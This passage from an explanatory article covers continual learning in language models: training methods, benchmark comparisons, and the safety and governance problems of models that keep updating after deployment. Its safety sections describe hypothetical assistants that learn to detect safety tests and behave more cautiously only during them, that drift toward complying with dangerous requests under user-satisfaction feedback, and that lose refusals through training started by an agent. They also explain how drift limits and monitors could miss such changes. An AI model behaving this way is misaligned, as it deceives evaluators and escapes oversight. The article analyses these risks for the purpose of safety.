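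In the second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about recent material, and the program trains a separate copy of the model on each text it selects. The model earns a reward for a text if the copy trained on it then does better at the task. Over time the model learns to write texts that are useful to train on.

One experiment tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had studied but could no longer see.

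| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written practice texts | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain came from the practice texts, an idea that SEAL already used. The full method beat SEAL by two to three points.

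Another test measured forgetting more directly, by having models learn to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, neither of which was in their pre-training data. A model given both languages only in its context lost most of what it had gained on each. A version with three levels of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot at least one of the two languages.

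The method also improved mathematics scores. Across three competition tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.4% at the start, 63.1% after GRPO and 64.8% after sleep training. On a set of abstract puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights reached 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. However, the final test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had filtered out puzzles that were unsolvable under standard settings.

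These results are promising, but the models that learned this way had at most about 8 billion weights, and two languages or 200 passages are very little compared with the millions of conversations a chatbot has in a day. The method only partly addresses Liu's objections, because the model writes some of its own training data but people still choose the tasks and supply the measure of success used to decide which dreams to reward.

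Others want to write information into the weights more directly while the model is in use. In *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, Hernández-Lobato (2026) proposes a second network that turns what a user supplies into a small change to the main model's weights and updates that change during the session. The information would then no longer take up space in the context.

### Which method suits which kind of change?

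A model can need updating because it meets a new subject, a fact has changed, or a pattern is slowly shifting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on these three cases and found that none handled them all. Most tests used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off.

Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, don't change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of advice. SFT, GRPO, SDFT and SDPO change all the weights, and the last two also keep the model close to its own previous version. Cartridges trains a small separate component for each stage, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

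The researchers trained the model on a series of stages and tested it on all of them after each one. If R(i, j) is its accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, and there are K stages, then

backward transfer = average of R(K, j) − R(j, j) over the stages before the last

Suppose a model learns three tasks in turn. Its score on the first falls from 80% just after learning it to 60% after learning all three, and its score on the second falls from 70% to 65%. Its backward transfer is the average of these two changes, −12.5 points, and a negative figure means forgetting.

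| Kind of change | Test | Worked best | Worked badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT, the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Changed facts | Wikipedia edits between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO learned new facts with little damage to old ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
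| Slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015–2020 | SDFT and Cartridges, on later years | GRPO, GEPA and ACE |

The methods that stay close to the previous version did well at adding knowledge but struggled to remove old beliefs. GRPO did the reverse. It can learn a changed fact if the reward clearly marks the new answer as right, but when the reward is mostly noise, as with share prices, it reinforces lucky guesses.

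GEPA learned the changed facts best, with a score of 0.24 out of 1 in the last round, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Because the model's weights had not changed, a developer could restore the old answers by deleting the new prompt. After SFT or reinforcement learning, restoring them requires a saved copy of the earlier weights.

The share-price result is somewhat doubtful. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on later years but stayed at about 50%, no better than chance, on the years it had already trained on. Luck may account for part of the rise, because fewer later years remain for testing as training advances.

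A fourth test used chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the last. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from 0% to 40.0%. Both notes and weight changes can help, but they were tested on different models, so we can't tell which helps more. On ten-step chains, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

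### Safety tests that go out of date

When evaluators test a model with fixed weights, their results apply to the model people will use until the next version. If the weights kept changing, people could soon be using a model that differs from the one tested. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at the 2026 Davos meeting that earlier safety tests might then no longer be valid.

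The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant to illustrate the problem. The assistant learns from users' corrections and from whether they accept its suggestions. It might pick up attack methods from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than at other times.

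The model could become less likely to refuse requests even without an attack. When it refuses, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards the model for satisfying users, it learns to give way when someone objects. The feedback can't correct this, because a malicious user who gets what he wanted is satisfied too. This is a thought experiment, but it involves the same kind of training signal as the GPT-4o update.

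Such a change could be too gradual for ordinary testing to detect. Suppose the assistant complies with 1% of dangerous requests, and each update multiplies the odds of complying by 1.01. After ten updates the rate is 1.1%, so a test with 1,000 dangerous requests would find about 11 failures instead of 10. After about 460 updates the rate is 50%. If the developer only compared the model with its state ten updates earlier, every early comparison would look reassuring.

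Training on one kind of conversation can alter behaviour in others, as in emergent misalignment. Evaluators would therefore have to retest the model on more than the subjects users had recently discussed.

The effects would depend largely on whether all users share one set of changing weights. If they do, one group's feedback affects the answers everyone gets, and a hostile group could try to exploit that. If each user has a separate copy, harmful feedback affects only that user's copy, but there are as many models to test as there are users. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that continued learning would undermine laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, because a model below the threshold could gain abilities while in use.

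Liability would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent who caused the change had no way to foresee it, and the developer, who had the expertise, no longer controlled the model.

### Proposed safeguards

The Oxford initiative suggests several remedies but says none is fully developed. One is a limit on drift, which would require a new evaluation whenever the model moved too far from the version evaluators tested. Measuring drift from that version rather than from the last update would catch the slow erosion in the example above, provided the measure was sensitive to it.

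A limit on the average change across all conversations could miss a dangerous change in rare ones. Suppose dangerous requests make up one conversation in 100,000, and the model goes from refusing 99% of them to refusing 1%. If we count only whether it refuses, the KL divergence between the old and new models on those requests is about 4.5, which is large. Averaged over all conversations, it is 0.000045, which almost any limit would allow. The distance between the old and new weights is no better a guide, since *RL's Razor* found that it predicted forgetting poorly. A useful limit would have to be measured on a separate set of dangerous requests, and it would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to include.

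Developers could also keep detailed logs of what the model learned from, so that investigators could reconstruct how its behaviour changed. But the logs wouldn't show which training items caused the change, because each update affects many other answers through the shared weights. The logs would also contain users' conversations, and Wilf-Townsend expects that continuous monitoring of individual users' models could raise serious privacy concerns.

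A third proposal aims to guarantee the safety behaviour by keeping it in parts of the network that stay fixed while other parts learn. However, current training spreads refusals through the same weights as other abilities, and nobody has shown how to confine them to one part. Even a fixed part would receive its input from parts that had changed, and might no longer detect a dangerous request. The separation also offers little protection where people or programs can retrain the whole model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* found that training started by an AI agent during routine software maintenance can remove learned refusals.

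Regulators could instead test continuously. The Oxford initiative objects that the model would learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming safer. A developer could avoid this by testing a saved copy with learning switched off. The results would be accurate for that copy but wouldn't show how the live model would respond to the next month's feedback. To learn that, evaluators would have to give a copy realistic streams of feedback with learning switched on and test how it behaved afterwards, which would be more expensive.

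Checking the network's internals might be quicker. If researchers knew which features produce refusals, a program could check after every update that those features still worked, perhaps before any change showed in the model's answers. Most current methods describe a network at one moment. Tracking features across versions with a single autoencoder is a step towards such checks, but it can miss some changes.

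### The case for learning in use

Fixed weights have disadvantages too. The weights of a coding assistant trained in January contain no information about software released in March, and the assistant can repeat a mistake that the same team has corrected many times. Fixed weights also preserve weaknesses, so KataGo's attackers could use the same trick in game after game.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups whose business depends on some form of continual learning, though often through notes or revised instructions rather than changes to the weights. It argues that continual learning could save money, because a company that puts the same documents in the context at every session pays to process them each time. It also argues that some expertise consists of judgements that people can demonstrate but not fully write down.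 If so, training on many examples and corrections might teach a model expertise that notes cannot fully convey.

The opposing view is that notes, retrieval and longer contexts will be enough without updating the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. Because these methods are also easier to inspect and undo, Gradient Flow expects them to spread first, followed by weight updates in high-volume work with clear feedback.

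Lambert's objection is about incentives. Transformer compares continual learning to social media feeds, which adapt to users' interests in real time, and quotes his warning that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company's AI system could have dystopian results. Given the course companies are on, Lambert would rather they didn't offer continual learning to the public. The GPT-4o update gives his worry some support, because user ratings helped produce a model that told users what they wanted to hear.

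### Has any developer released such a model?

In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed systems do not change their weights while in use. In October, Google Research still described language models as largely static once deployed.

Anthropic's staff had expected faster progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google's description suggests that this had not happened in widely used products by late October. Developers may have unannounced systems, though, and people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying".

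The gap between versions is already short in narrower products. By late 2025, the coding company Cursor was updating its Tab model several times a day. Updates that frequent leave only hours to test each version, so a developer could lose much of the benefit of fixed weights without letting a model learn during a conversation.
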